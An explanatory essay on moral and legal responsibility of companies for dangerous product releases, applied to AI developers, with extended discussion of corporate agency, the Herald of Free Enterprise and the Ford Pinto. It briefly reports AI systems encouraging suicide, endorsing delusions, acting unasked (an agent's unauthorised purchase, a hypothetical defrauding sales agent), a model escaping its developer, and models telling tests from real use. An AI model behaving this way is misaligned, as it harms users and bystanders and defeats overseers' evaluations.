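# Corporate responsibility for dangerous product releases, and complicity in the harm that follows

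## What does it mean to hold a company responsible for what follows a release?

Corporate responsibility for dangerous products concerns what a company owes, morally and legally, when a product it released injures people. The injured person may be the customer, someone the customer attacked, or a bystander with no connection to the company. Philosophers discuss this responsibility in terms of blame and of complicity, which is responsibility for contributing to someone else's wrong. Lawyers deal with it mostly under tort law, the branch of private law that lets injured people claim compensation from whoever wronged them.

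Artificial intelligence is a difficult new case for both groups. American courts have begun to hear their first sizeable batch of suits over general-purpose AI models. Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a dozen, some of which allege that a chatbot encouraged a user's suicide. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, agreed to settle five such cases, leaving the legal questions in them open.

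People in these disputes use "responsible" to mean several different things. *Hart on Responsibility* recounts how the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to separate four of them: the responsibility that comes with a role, such as commanding a ship; responsibility for causing something; liability to blame or punishment; and the mental capacity to answer for one's conduct. It is especially easy with companies to slide from "they caused it" to "they are to blame" to "they should pay", but each step needs its own argument.

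### Causing harm, deserving blame, owing money

*Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), an article on criminal law, uses the example of a guest who knocks over a valuable vase in his host's hallway. If a running child shoves him into the vase, the guest has helped to cause the breakage, but nobody should blame him, since he had no control over it. If he simply wasn't looking, he is to blame, and his host could sue him for the price of the vase. He is still not guilty of criminal damage in England, because that offence requires that he intended the damage or realised he might cause it. If he was born clumsy and was trying as hard as he could, he seems to have a decent moral excuse. It will not help him against a claim for compensation, because courts compare his conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, not with the best he could manage.

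The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes the leading case on this point. A farmer was warned that his hayrick might catch fire by itself. He tried to reduce the risk but made it worse, and the fire spread to a neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had acted to the best of his abilities but still held him liable.

So a defendant can owe compensation without deserving much blame. The opposite case, in which a company deserves blame but owes nothing, probably matters more for risky releases. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose argument the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* discusses, imagined a group of people who all drive home drunk, some of whom hurt someone on the way. Only the drivers who have accidents are guilty of the injuries, but Feinberg thought it did not follow that they were more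 at fault than the rest. The same reasoning applies to two companies that take the same risk on the same evidence when only one of them ends up in court.

*Legal and Moral Responsibility* also distinguishes blame from answerability, which comes earlier. If a driver hits your parked car, you can fairly demand an explanation, and criticise her for leaving without giving one, before you know whether she was at fault. She may have swerved to miss a child. A company whose product has hurt someone seems to be in the same position, since people can press it for an account of what it knew without yet accusing it of anything. Criminal courts usually work differently, because the prosecution must first prove both the act and the guilty mind. To avoid conviction under British food law, however, a shopkeeper who has sold unsafe food must prove that she took all reasonable precautions.

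Tort claims are easier to win than prosecutions in one respect. The state has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while an injured person who sues has to show only that each element of her claim is more probable than not.

### Grades of fault

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, defines four grades of fault, which Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks from most to least culpable. A person acts with purpose when he aims to cause the harm, and with knowledge when he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. He is reckless when he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent when he should have noticed such a risk but didn't. Both of these lower grades also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, which is more than the ordinary carelessness that is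 enough in tort.

Companies almost never aim to kill anyone, so purpose is rarely at issue. If a developer's staff find before launch that a model gives usable advice on making a poison, and the managers launch it unchanged, the charge against the managers is recklessness. Much of the argument will then be over whether the model's benefits justified the risk. If nobody tested for this but a careful firm would have, the charge is negligence.

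Knowledge is harder to apply as a test of responsibility. A company with hundreds of millions of users can be practically certain that its product will play a part in somebody's death, but so can any large car maker. Societies permit driving although everyone knows that it will kill a certain number of people each year. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this a collective "Decision for Accidents", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Statistical certainty alone therefore can't be enough for blame, which must also depend on what the firm knew about the particular danger and what it could have done about it.

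### Duty of care and strict liability

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming people in her position. English judges long kept this duty narrow for manufacturers. Usually only people who had a contract with the maker could sue, unless the goods were dangerous in themselves or the maker knew they were dangerous. In *Winterbottom v. Wright*, an 1842 case about a badly built coach that broke down, one judge warned that if courts went one step beyond the contracting parties, there was "no reason why we should not go fifty".

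In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932, Scottish Law Reports), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by three to two that a manufacturer can owe a duty of reasonable care to a consumer with whom it has no contract. Mary Donoghue said that a friend had bought her a ginger beer in a Paisley café, and that after she drank some of it, a decomposed snail floated out of the opaque bottle. The Lords assumed her story was true in order to decide the legal question. They held that the duty applies when a manufacturer sends out food or drink meant to reach the consumer as it left the factory, with no reasonable possibility that anyone will examine it on the way. The reasoning extends fairly easily to a chatbot that reaches the public just as its developer built it. It is less clear how it applies to a model that another firm has altered before it reaches the public.

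Courts impose strict liability for some activities, meaning the defendant is liable for harm without proof of carelessness. *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003), an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, contrasts driving with blasting. A driver breaches her duty only if she injures someone by driving negligently, while someone who blasts with dynamite has to pay for the injuries he causes however careful he was.

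In the simple economic model that the entry sets out, strict liability does not make people more careful than a fault rule does. Suppose that an accident would certainly happen without a precaution, and would cost the victim $100. Under either rule, a rational firm takes the precaution if it costs $90, because otherwise it will owe $100, and skips it if it costs $110. In the second case, the victim bears the $100 loss under a fault rule, and the firm bears it under strict liability.

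In Ramakrishnan's reading of current American law, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. It is unsettled whether an AI model counts as a product, which could allow claims based on defects in its design or warnings.

A company's product may also harm someone through another person's crime. In a bank robbery, the robber is the principal wrongdoer, and the friend who waits outside in the getaway car is his accomplice. The garage that sold them petrol also contributed, but its owner is not an accomplice if he knew nothing of their plan. For suppliers who knew something, there is a long-running dispute about whether knowledge is enough to make them accomplices or whether they must also want the crime to succeed. A supplier who carelessly gives something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it can be negligent without being an accomplice.

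### From developer to user

A developer trains an AI model, and a deployer uses it to build a service, such as a tutoring app or a medical assistant, for users. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. Deployers can change a model considerably by giving it standing instructions, connecting it to other software, or fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly fine-tunes a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases and misdiagnoses a patient as a result. The university may well be liable, but he doubts that any court would make the developer pay too, unless the developer had reason to suspect that the university would be careless.

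How much a developer can do once something goes wrong depends on how it released the model. Most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are hosted services that users reach through a website or a programming interface. The developer keeps the weights, the numbers produced in training that determine how the model behaves, so it can watch for suspicious use, suspend an account or correct a fault after launch. These safeguards are imperfect. Britain's AI Security Institute, which Ramakrishnan quotes, found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

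A developer can also widen access gradually, or give some users more access than others. In 2019 OpenAI released the smallest version of a language model and withheld the larger ones because it feared misuse. More recently, Anthropic gave a powerful model to selected parties, including organizations that maintain critical infrastructure, before releasing it more broadly. Staged access gives defenders some time to find and patch weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.

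A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control permanently, because it cannot recall the copies. Anyone can download the model and, with a little technical skill, train its safeguards away. Publishing the weights also has real benefits. It lets outside researchers study the model's inner workings, which they generally can't do through an interface, and it weakens the monopoly of a few large firms on advanced systems.

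Some dangers arise before any release. Developers use their strongest models internally, mainly to speed up AI research. Ramakrishnan reports that one such model has already escaped from a frontier company and caused mischief outside it. Thieves might also steal a model's weights. A liability rule limited to products that a company sells would cover neither danger.

### Three routes to harm

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. Systemic risks are hard to trace to any one release. To work out who is responsible, it helps to separate malfunctions in which the model served its user badly from those in which it did something no one had asked for.

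| Route from release to harm | Example | Question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| The product fails its user | A chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager to kill himself | Was the product defective, or the firm careless towards its own user? |
| A user misuses it against others | A novice learns to hack from an AI tutor and empties a stranger's crypto wallet | When does supplying the means make a firm complicit in the crime, or negligent for enabling it? |
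| The model acts harmfully unasked | An AI sales agent defrauds a customer, though nobody told it to | Who answers when no human being chose the harmful act? |

The examples are adapted from Ramakrishnan's hypotheticals. In the hacking case, he finds it highly implausible that the developer should pay merely because its release made the theft possible. He also rejects the view, which he attributes to some in the industry, that developers should never be liable for misuse. AI systems acting without being asked have so far caused both trivial and more worrying harm. In one trivial case, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31 of a journalist's money on a dozen eggs, though no instruction warranted the purchase.

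Actual disputes can fit more than one row. In another of Ramakrishnan's hypotheticals, a chatbot endorses a psychotic man's belief that his mother is conspiring to kill him, and he then kills her. The plaintiff in a December 2025 suit against OpenAI makes similar allegations. In such a case the product has failed its user and the user has attacked someone else, so a court might have to consider both whether the product was defective and the son's responsibility.

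### Why catastrophe is harder

Most of these ideas developed from accidents with one victim or a few. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, nearly all the victims would be people who had never dealt with the firm, whereas Donoghue had at least drunk the manufacturer's ginger beer. Product-liability law focuses largely on consumers' interests, and Ramakrishnan worries that this focus could distort a jury's thinking when other people are at risk too.

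The probabilities of harm are low, and nobody has measured them well. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not establish how likely such help was. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers may miss dangerous abilities.

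Fault is hard to judge when the probability of a catastrophe is uncertain. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a $100 million safeguard would prevent it. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $1 billion, and omitting the safeguard looks careless. The same safeguard looks excessive if the chance is one in a million, because the expected loss is then $1 million. If a developer cannot tell which probability is closer to the truth, it is hard to judge whether the risk it took was "substantial", as recklessness requires.

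A firm that never investigates its product's risks will also have less to explain in court. Ramakrishnan thinks the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which he finds disturbing because society depends so heavily on developers to discover them. An injured person can bring a negligence claim against a firm that failed to test, but has to show what a careful firm would have done, and probably what it would have found.

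The damage could also be more than any firm can pay, which would make the company what lawyers call judgment-proof. A company with $50 billion loses the same $50 billion whether the harm comes to $100 billion or $1 trillion, so the prospect of damages gives it no added reason to prevent the larger harm. Insurance might fill part of the gap, but Ramakrishnan expects insurers to have trouble covering general-purpose models because they can be misused in so many ways. For risks this large, he finds it plausible that preventing the harm matters far more than fairness between the two sides in a lawsuit. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check developers' precautions in advance, whichever liability rule the courts adopt.

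## Can a company itself be to blame, or only the people in it?

People who call a developer reckless for launching a model often don't make clear whether they mean the company or the managers who approved the launch. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can deserve blame at all. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, calls the two sides individualism and collectivism. Individualists think only human beings can deserve blame, so the company can't deserve any in addition to the people involved. Collectivists think some organised groups can deserve it too, in extreme cases even when none of their members does.

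The law treats a company as a person that can own property, sign contracts and pay damages. Lawmakers can create a legal person simply for convenience, so this status doesn't settle whether a company itself can be to blame.

### Can a firm have reasons of its own?

The philosopher Peter French made the best-known case for blaming companies in his 1979 paper "The Corporation as a Moral Person". According to lecture notes from Youngstown State University, French distinguished two kinds of accountability. One comes from a relationship, such as a contract or an appointment, and the other comes from causing an event through one's own intentional act. A company can be accountable in the second way only if we can see it as acting intentionally, independently of what any identifiable people inside it do.

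French thought companies can do this because each has a "corporate internal decision structure". Part of the structure is an organisation chart, which shows who decides what and at which level. The rest is a set of rules, usually in company policy, for recognising when a decision counts as the company's. When the right people follow the procedure and the result fits the policy, the company has acted for its own reasons, whatever those people privately wanted.

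Suppose a developer's policy is to launch a model when its benefits outweigh its risks, and a release committee votes to launch. One member wants her bonus and another is tired of arguing. On French's view, the company's reason for launching was its judgment that the benefits outweighed the risks, not either member's motive, and we can criticise the company for that judgment. If an engineer had instead secretly published the model's weights, then on French's view the company did not release the model, although it may have been careless in guarding it.

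The philosopher John Danley objected that only people can intend anything. According to Youngstown State University's notes on his reply, he also argued that these decision structures do not reflect how companies actually decide. This objection is fair for a firm whose chief executive sets the launch date in private and has a committee approve it afterwards. French could reply that the relevant structure is the one people actually follow. But if one person makes all the decisions, it is hard to see what the company's reasons add to that person's.

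### Pettit's three conditions

In "Responsibility Incorporated" (2007), Philip Pettit first asked what makes any agent fit to be held responsible, and then whether a group could qualify. In his view, the agent must face a choice in which it could do something good or bad. It must be able to judge which option is better, which takes both understanding and access to the evidence. And it must have enough control to act on its judgment.

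A firm deciding whether to release a model that could help poisoners clearly faces the kind of choice that Pettit's conditions require. It can also judge that choice, because it can test the model, commission a report and record a finding that the danger is too great. List, who adapts Pettit's conditions, requires only that the agent have "reasonable access" to the relevant information. Under List's version, a firm that could easily have run a test but didn't cannot use its ignorance as an excuse.

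Control is harder to establish. A company has it if a finding of serious danger can stop a launch. If the safety team's reports go to a department with no say over releases, then Pettit's condition, read strictly, implies that the company is not fit to be blamed for launching. That would reward firms for organizing themselves so that safety findings cannot stop a launch. Pettit answers that we can sometimes hold a group responsible in order to make it become responsible, as parents do with teenagers. That seems a good reason to treat the firm as responsible, but it does not show that the firm deserved blame at the time, though the people who designed it that way had control all along.

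List's definition of an intentional agent is much less demanding. The agent must represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and be able to act on both, so even a thermostat could count. Most of the disagreement is therefore about moral judgment, in particular whether a company's judgment is anything more than the opinions of its staff.

### A committee that contradicts itself

Pettit and List argue that a company is more than the people in it, using a puzzle about voting called the discursive dilemma. Suppose all three members of a company's release committee agree to hold a product back if the danger is serious and the safeguards are inadequate, and otherwise to launch it.

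| | Is the danger serious? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Hold the product back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's votes are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. The committee finds by two to one that the danger is serious, and by two to one that the safeguards are inadequate. Under its own rule it should then hold the product back, but it votes two to one against doing so.

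The committee could avoid the contradiction by voting only on the first two questions and letting the rule settle the third. It would then hold the product back although most of its members want to launch. Suppose the rule adds a third condition, that there be no safer way to provide the same benefits, and each member rejects a different one of the three. Each condition would still pass by two to one, so the committee would hold the product back even though every member thinks it should launch.

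Other voting rules do not remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments on connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent opinions from the members, weights members equally and treats every question the same way. To be consistent, a group must give up one of these requirements, for instance by letting its answers to some questions settle the others.

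So a company's position on a question need not match what most of its decision-makers think. To predict what the company will do, you need to know its procedure as well as their opinions. This falls well short of showing that the company has a mind, because the committee's position still follows entirely from its members' votes and a rule they accepted. An individualist can say that three people agreed to be bound by a procedure and then followed it.

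The puzzle supports collectivism more strongly if the committee votes directly on the launch. Suppose B and C outvote A to launch the product, and somebody is badly hurt. B honestly thought the safeguards were good enough, and C honestly thought the danger was minor. If both had decent grounds, neither consciously ran a risk they thought unjustified. Yet the company's minutes record majority findings that should have stopped the launch. The company therefore seems to have been reckless even though no member of the committee was.

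An individualist would reply that any member could have seen from the minutes that the votes clashed, and that someone should have reopened the discussion. I find this convincing for a group of three, but less so for a large developer in which one team assesses the danger, another assesses the safeguards and a product committee votes a month later. In that case, perhaps only whoever designed the process had a good opportunity to put the findings together.

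### The Herald of Free Enterprise

Pettit's main real example is a ferry disaster. On 6 March 1987 the Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open. The sea flooded the car deck, and the ship capsized within minutes. The British government's summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), lists 193 deaths, although the official inquiry had confirmed only 188 when it reported in September 1987.

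The Independent's *When Tragedy Strikes, Who Is to Blame?* recounts that the inquiry found failings on board, including an assistant boatswain who was asleep, and in management. Mr Justice Sheen, who conducted it, concluded that the directors did not properly understand their duties. In a passage quoted in Francis Kean's article on corporate manslaughter, Sheen wrote that they "did not apply their minds" to what orders the ships needed for safety. He described the company as "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

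Prosecutors at first decided against charges. After an inquest returned a verdict of unlawful killing, they ordered a police investigation, and in 1989 they charged the company and seven people, ranging from the assistant boatswain to directors. The company, by then part of P&O, argued that only a human being could commit manslaughter. The court rejected that argument, but the trial collapsed in 1990 after 27 days. The Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses* reported that the judge found too little evidence to convict the company or five of the seven people, including the captain. The prosecution then dropped its case against the other two.

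Under English law at the time, a court could convict a company of manslaughter only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was personally guilty. List quotes a commentator who complained that the organisation's sloppiness had no legal significance because of this search for a guilty individual. Small firms were much easier to convict under this rule. Godalming College's *History of corporate manslaughter* describes the case of OLL Limited, a company with one owner, which was prosecuted after four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in 1993. The owner had been directly in charge of the activity centre where they were staying, so the court could convict both him and his company, which it fined £60,000.

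Parliament changed the rule with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that any one person is guilty. They must show that the way an organisation managed its activities caused a death and fell far below what could reasonably be expected. They must also show that senior managers played a substantial part in the failure. The jury may consider whether attitudes and accepted practices within the organisation encouraged it. This is fairly close to judging the company by its decision structure, as French proposed. Some legal scholars now want new corporate crimes written for AI.

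Prosecutions under the Act can fail. In *First case of corporate manslaughter against NHS trust collapses*, Dyer (2016) reported on the first such prosecution of a trust in Britain's National Health Service. The judge told the jury to acquit both the trust and an anaesthetist because neither had a case to answer.

I think philosophers should be careful about how much they conclude from the ferry case. List asks what would follow if nobody at the company had done wrong, but Sheen found that plenty of people had. The directors especially seem blameworthy on his findings, whether or not a court could convict them. The case shows that the law had no good way to deal with bad management spread across a company, but it does not show that there was moral blame which only the company could bear.

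List himself warns against concluding that companies can be guilty just because we want someone to blame. When individual blame seems too small for the harm, that may just be an unfortunate fact. He imagines a stampede that starts by freak accident and hurts people, although no pedestrian, police officer or official did anything wrong and there is no other culprit to find. List credits Hein Duijf with pointing out another possibility, that we have been asking too little of individuals.

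### The case against blaming firms

Early critics mostly argued that groups cannot act or form intentions because they have no minds of their own. The philosopher H. D. Lewis took that view in 1948. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) recounts that he also called collective responsibility "barbarous" and was outraged at the idea of blaming people for what others had done. Defenders of collective responsibility can answer that blaming a company is different from blaming everyone who works there.

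The legal scholar John Hasnas raises a more practical version of the worry. A company cannot go to prison, so any punishment falls on human beings. A large fine takes money from shareholders and may lead to employees losing their jobs, although most of these people had nothing to do with the offence. Hasnas thinks the main practical effect of calling companies morally responsible is to justify this kind of punishment. His argument is a reason to be careful with fines, but it does not show that the company did nothing wrong. It is also weaker against compensation, because the victim bears the loss if nobody else pays, and shareholders have at least profited from the business.

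Manuel Velasquez, whom Axeman lists among French's main challengers, argues that a company does not itself act. In his view, responsibility for an act belongs to whoever formed the intention and carried it out with their own body, and in a company, human beings always do both. Employees who follow a policy choose to follow it, and "the company intended" is only a manner of speaking. David Rönnegard adds that a moral agent must be able to choose its own intentions. He argues that a company cannot do this because what we call its choices are the products of its members' choices.

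The committee that holds a product back against every member's wishes is an awkward case for Velasquez, because no member intended to hold it back. He could say that they all intended to follow the procedure, knowing it might produce a decision they didn't want. That reply works, but it makes the members responsible more for the procedure than for the particular decision.

Amy Sepinwall, another critic, argues that when we blame someone, we want them to feel guilt, and a company cannot feel anything. If it publishes an apology, only its employees can feel sorry. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a more radical argument that anything with a mind must be conscious, so companies, which are not conscious, have no minds and cannot be accountable.

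Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess replied to this kind of objection in "Corporate Crocodile Tears?" (2016). They think the important thing about guilt is its function. A person who feels guilt recognises that she did wrong, wants to make amends and becomes less likely to do it again. A company can have states that serve the same function. Suppose a developer concludes after an injury that its launch was wrong, records that conclusion, pays the victim without being forced to and gives its safety team a veto over future launches. If it did this because it recognised the wrong, and not merely to avoid a lawsuit, Björnsson and Hess would say it has the equivalent of guilt.

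Whether a company itself can be to blame depends on what blame is for. A company can respond in the right way if we blame people to get them to acknowledge a wrong and change, but not if part of the point is that the wrongdoer should suffer from knowing what he did. It also seems hard to tell from outside whether a company recognised a wrong or only calculated that showing contrition would cost it less, though we have the same trouble with people.

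In *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*, Smiley thinks both sides wrongly assume that all moral responsibility requires the ability to act and intend in a particular sense. She agrees with the critics that groups lack this ability. But the requirement belongs to a notion of blame that she traces to Kant, in which guilt is a fact about an agent's free will, regardless of how people actually blame one another. She finds this notion doubtful even for individuals, because it requires a very strong kind of free will and because social expectations affect whom we count as the cause of a harm. She would ask instead whether groups can produce bad things and be blamed for them.

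Smiley is also unconvinced that our anger at companies shows we are right to blame them. The anger may be unjustified, or it may really be aimed at the people who run them. Axeman similarly suggests that people who condemn a company may be trying to get it to accept that it caused the harm or should pay for it. These suggestions make it easier to hold a company responsible, but they also make the charge less serious, because a company that is "to blame" in Smiley's sense need not have anything like a guilty mind.

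A company can probably owe an explanation and fail badly by standards that apply to it as an organisation. It can answer for its testing policy in a way that no single employee can. It is much less certain whether a company can also deserve blame exactly as a person does, but its staff's conduct matters even if it can't.

### What is left for the people inside?

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing, where a single system may contain the work of many programmers.

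Griffin, Green and Welie examine this question for AI in *Excuses, excuses* (2025), using existing studies in which researchers asked developers about their moral agency. They argue that AI developers are central to the business but marginal as moral agents, and that this is unjustifiable. Developers in the studies saw themselves as responsible for more than their job descriptions. However, they lacked a strong professional community that could scrutinise their choices, and their workplaces often made it hard to act on their moral views. What developers told researchers may differ from what they would do shortly before a launch, but the findings suggest that the excuses associated with many hands come partly from how companies organise work.

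"I only did a small part" is a weak excuse if the person knew what the part was for. Someone who writes the code that switches off a safeguard has done little of the work, but may have done the part that made the harm possible. "I didn't know" is a better excuse, unless the person avoided finding out. "My manager decided" can reduce an engineer's blame for the launch, but not for a misleading report she gave the manager.

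Executives usually bear the most responsibility, because they have both the information and the power to stop a release. They are also responsible for how the company makes decisions. If a warning never reached the chief executive because she had set up the company in a way that slowed bad news, she is partly to blame for not knowing. If it did reach her and she overruled her staff, she owes them and the public a reason. The same issue arises in OpenAI's disputed internal decision about referring a user to the police.

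An engineer or tester has less control. One who finds a dangerous ability, reports it clearly and keeps raising it has done much of what her position allows. It is harder to say when she should refuse to work on the release, resign or warn people outside the firm. That seems to depend on how bad the danger is and whether she could prevent it. An engineer whose skills the firm can't easily replace has more influence, so she has a weaker excuse for staying silent.

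Most investors know little about a particular release and cannot stop it. They may lose money if the company has to pay damages, but that doesn't mean they deserve blame. But an investor with a board seat who sees the safety report and pushes for an early launch is in much the same position as an executive.

A company and its members can both be to blame. Garrett (1989) described the appeal of the idea that some corporate blame cannot pass to individuals even in principle, since it would satisfy people outraged by a company while letting others insist that its managers were innocent. But the company's guilt does not show that its managers are innocent, nor does it reduce any blame they deserve. When two people plan a robbery together, the guilt of one does not lessen the guilt of the other. A company may be at fault for having no procedure to stop a dangerous launch, and its directors may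 be at fault for never creating one.

British prosecutors can likewise pursue an organisation and the people in it at the same time. *Corporate manslaughter and public bodies* (Longfield and Moore, 2016) describes the hospital case, in which prosecutors charged the trust under the 2007 Act and the anaesthetist with gross negligence manslaughter. The court had to consider the evidence against each, and it cleared both because the evidence was too weak.

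## When is it wrong to release a dangerous product?

A company deserves blame for a release only if the release was wrong, and many dangerous products are not wrong to sell. Ladders, kitchen knives and cars injure people every year, yet most of us are glad we can buy them. Whether a release is wrong seems to depend on how much the company could have reduced the danger and whether the people exposed to it agreed to accept the risk.

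### What a firm owes buyers and everyone else

Manuel Velasquez, the philosopher who denies that companies themselves act, sets out three standards in his textbook *Business Ethics* (1982). One of them, the contract view, holds that a firm's duties come from the sale. The firm must supply what it promised, disclose the dangers it knows about, and not deceive or pressure the buyer. Someone who buys a cheap ladder after reading that it holds only 80 kilograms has no grounds for complaint if it breaks under 100. The contract view respects people's choices, but it assumes that buyers can judge what the seller tells them. It also doesn't protect people who never bought the product. If a hacker uses an AI model to empty a stranger's bank account, the stranger never saw the model's terms or warnings.

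The due-care view holds that makers must take reasonable steps to prevent injuries they can foresee, because they usually know far more about their products than buyers do. A disclaimer in the sale does not remove this duty. Velasquez is mainly concerned with consumers, but the reasoning applies at least as well to bystanders, who know even less about the product. It is hard to decide what counts as reasonable, because a maker can nearly always make its product a little safer by spending more.

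The social-costs view amounts to strict liability for defects. A firm should pay for the injuries that defects in its product cause, however careful it was. The product's price then reflects the cost of those injuries, and bystanders receive compensation as well as buyers. Critics think it unfair to charge a firm for a danger it could not have known about. The view is also an odd guide to whether to release a product, because it determines only who pays afterwards. It would allow a firm to launch a product it expected to kill people, provided the firm could afford the payments.

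### The Ford Pinto

Ford began designing the Pinto in 1968, aiming for a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. Its styling required a fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only nine or ten inches of space to absorb a crash. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, a California appeal court judgment, Justice Tamura (1981) recounts that the tanks punctured and leaked when Ford tested rear impacts at 21 miles an hour.

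In May 1972 Lily Gray's six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway, and another car hit it at between 28 and 37 miles an hour. The Pinto caught fire. Gray died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns over his whole body. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and deter others. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld the reduced award. Ford made over $983 million after tax in 1976, which means it earned $3.5 million in less than a day and a half.

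According to Tamura, Ford could have fixed the problem for $15.30 a car. A stronger rear structure, a smooth axle, a better bumper and more crush space would together have made the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles an hour. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, testified that top management knew about the danger and went ahead to save money. An appeal court reads the evidence in the light most favourable to the side that won at trial, so this is largely the plaintiffs' version. But Copp's successor admitted that the test results had gone up the chain of command.

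On the contract view, Ford wronged Gray, assuming nobody told her about the tests when she bought the car. Grimshaw had bought nothing, so the contract view gives him little basis for a complaint. The due-care view protects both of them, and on the court's account of the facts, Ford failed to take due care. On the social-costs view, Ford would owe them both compensation even if its engineers could not have discovered the fault.

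In 1980, however, a jury acquitted Ford in a criminal case over the Pinto. Three teenage girls had died in Indiana in 1978 when a van hit their Pinto from behind, and a grand jury had indicted the company for reckless homicide. Epstein, a law professor, reported that Ford had the trial moved to the small town of Winamac because of the danger of local prejudice.

The acquittal does not show that selling the car was acceptable. The philosopher John Danley points out in *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) that the charge concerned only how Ford had handled the car's recall. Ford's lawyer defended the design too, in case the jurors thought it was on trial. The prosecution also had to meet the criminal standard of proof.

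### What the famous memo was for

The Pinto is notorious mainly because of a 1973 memo in which Ford staff compared the cost of preventing fuel fires with the value of the lives and property saved. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) gives the memo's figures.

| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
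| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| Cars to alter | 11 million | $11 | $121 million |
| Light trucks to alter | 1.5 million | $11 | $16.5 million |
| **Cost** | | | **$137.5 million** |

The arithmetic is sound. Viscusi gives the benefit as $49.6 million because he adds the rounded amounts, but the unrounded amounts total $49.53 million.

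In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* presented the memo as proof that Ford had found it cheaper to pay for Pinto victims in court than to fix the car. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz corrected this in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991). According to a summary of his findings in the trade publication WardsAuto, the memo concerned American vehicles in general and dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear-end crashes. Ford wrote it for federal regulators who were considering a new safety rule, and did not include the cost of lawsuits. The 12.5 million vehicles in the memo cannot all have been Pintos, because Ford built only about 3.15 million of them. Ford also wrote the memo in 1973, three years after the Pinto went on sale, so it cannot have influenced the decision to launch the car.

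The value that Ford put on a life was still much too low. WardsAuto, following Schwartz, says that Ford used a figure because regulators did, while Viscusi traces the $200,000 to typical court awards. Viscusi objects that such awards mostly replace the dead person's lost income, and would rather ask what people will pay to avoid a small risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $910 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $9.1 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used that value when Viscusi wrote. It is roughly $1.7 million in 1973 dollars, and the memo's conclusion reverses at any value above about $690,000.

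Correcting the myth does not clear Ford, because there is better evidence against the company. Viscusi quotes an internal Ford memo, from a later case over a death in a Mustang II, that recommended delaying fuel-system safety measures "on all affected cars until 1976" to save $20.9 million. That memo was about Ford's own cars and money. The appeal court in *Grimshaw* likewise relied on a report about the savings from delaying repairs, along with the crash tests.

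Schwartz also doubted that the Pinto was an unusually deadly car. Danley cites his figures, which show that the Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million cars per year, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally. But the Pinto's death rate from fires after rear-end crashes was about 22 percent higher than its competitors'. A car with an ordinary overall record can still have a fault that its maker ought to fix, particularly when the fix costs $15.30.

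### Weighing the burden against the expected loss

The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for due care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). A defendant who skips the precaution is careless if B is less than P times L.

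The cost of repairing the Pinto was closer to the value of the lives lost than the car's reputation suggests. Repairing 3.15 million cars at $15.30 each would have cost about $48 million. Federal investigators counted 27 deaths up to mid-1977 in rear-end crashes where a Pinto caught fire. Valued at $1.7 million each, those deaths come to about $46 million. Counting later deaths and people who survived with burns would favour the repair, though some of the 27 might have died whatever Ford had done.

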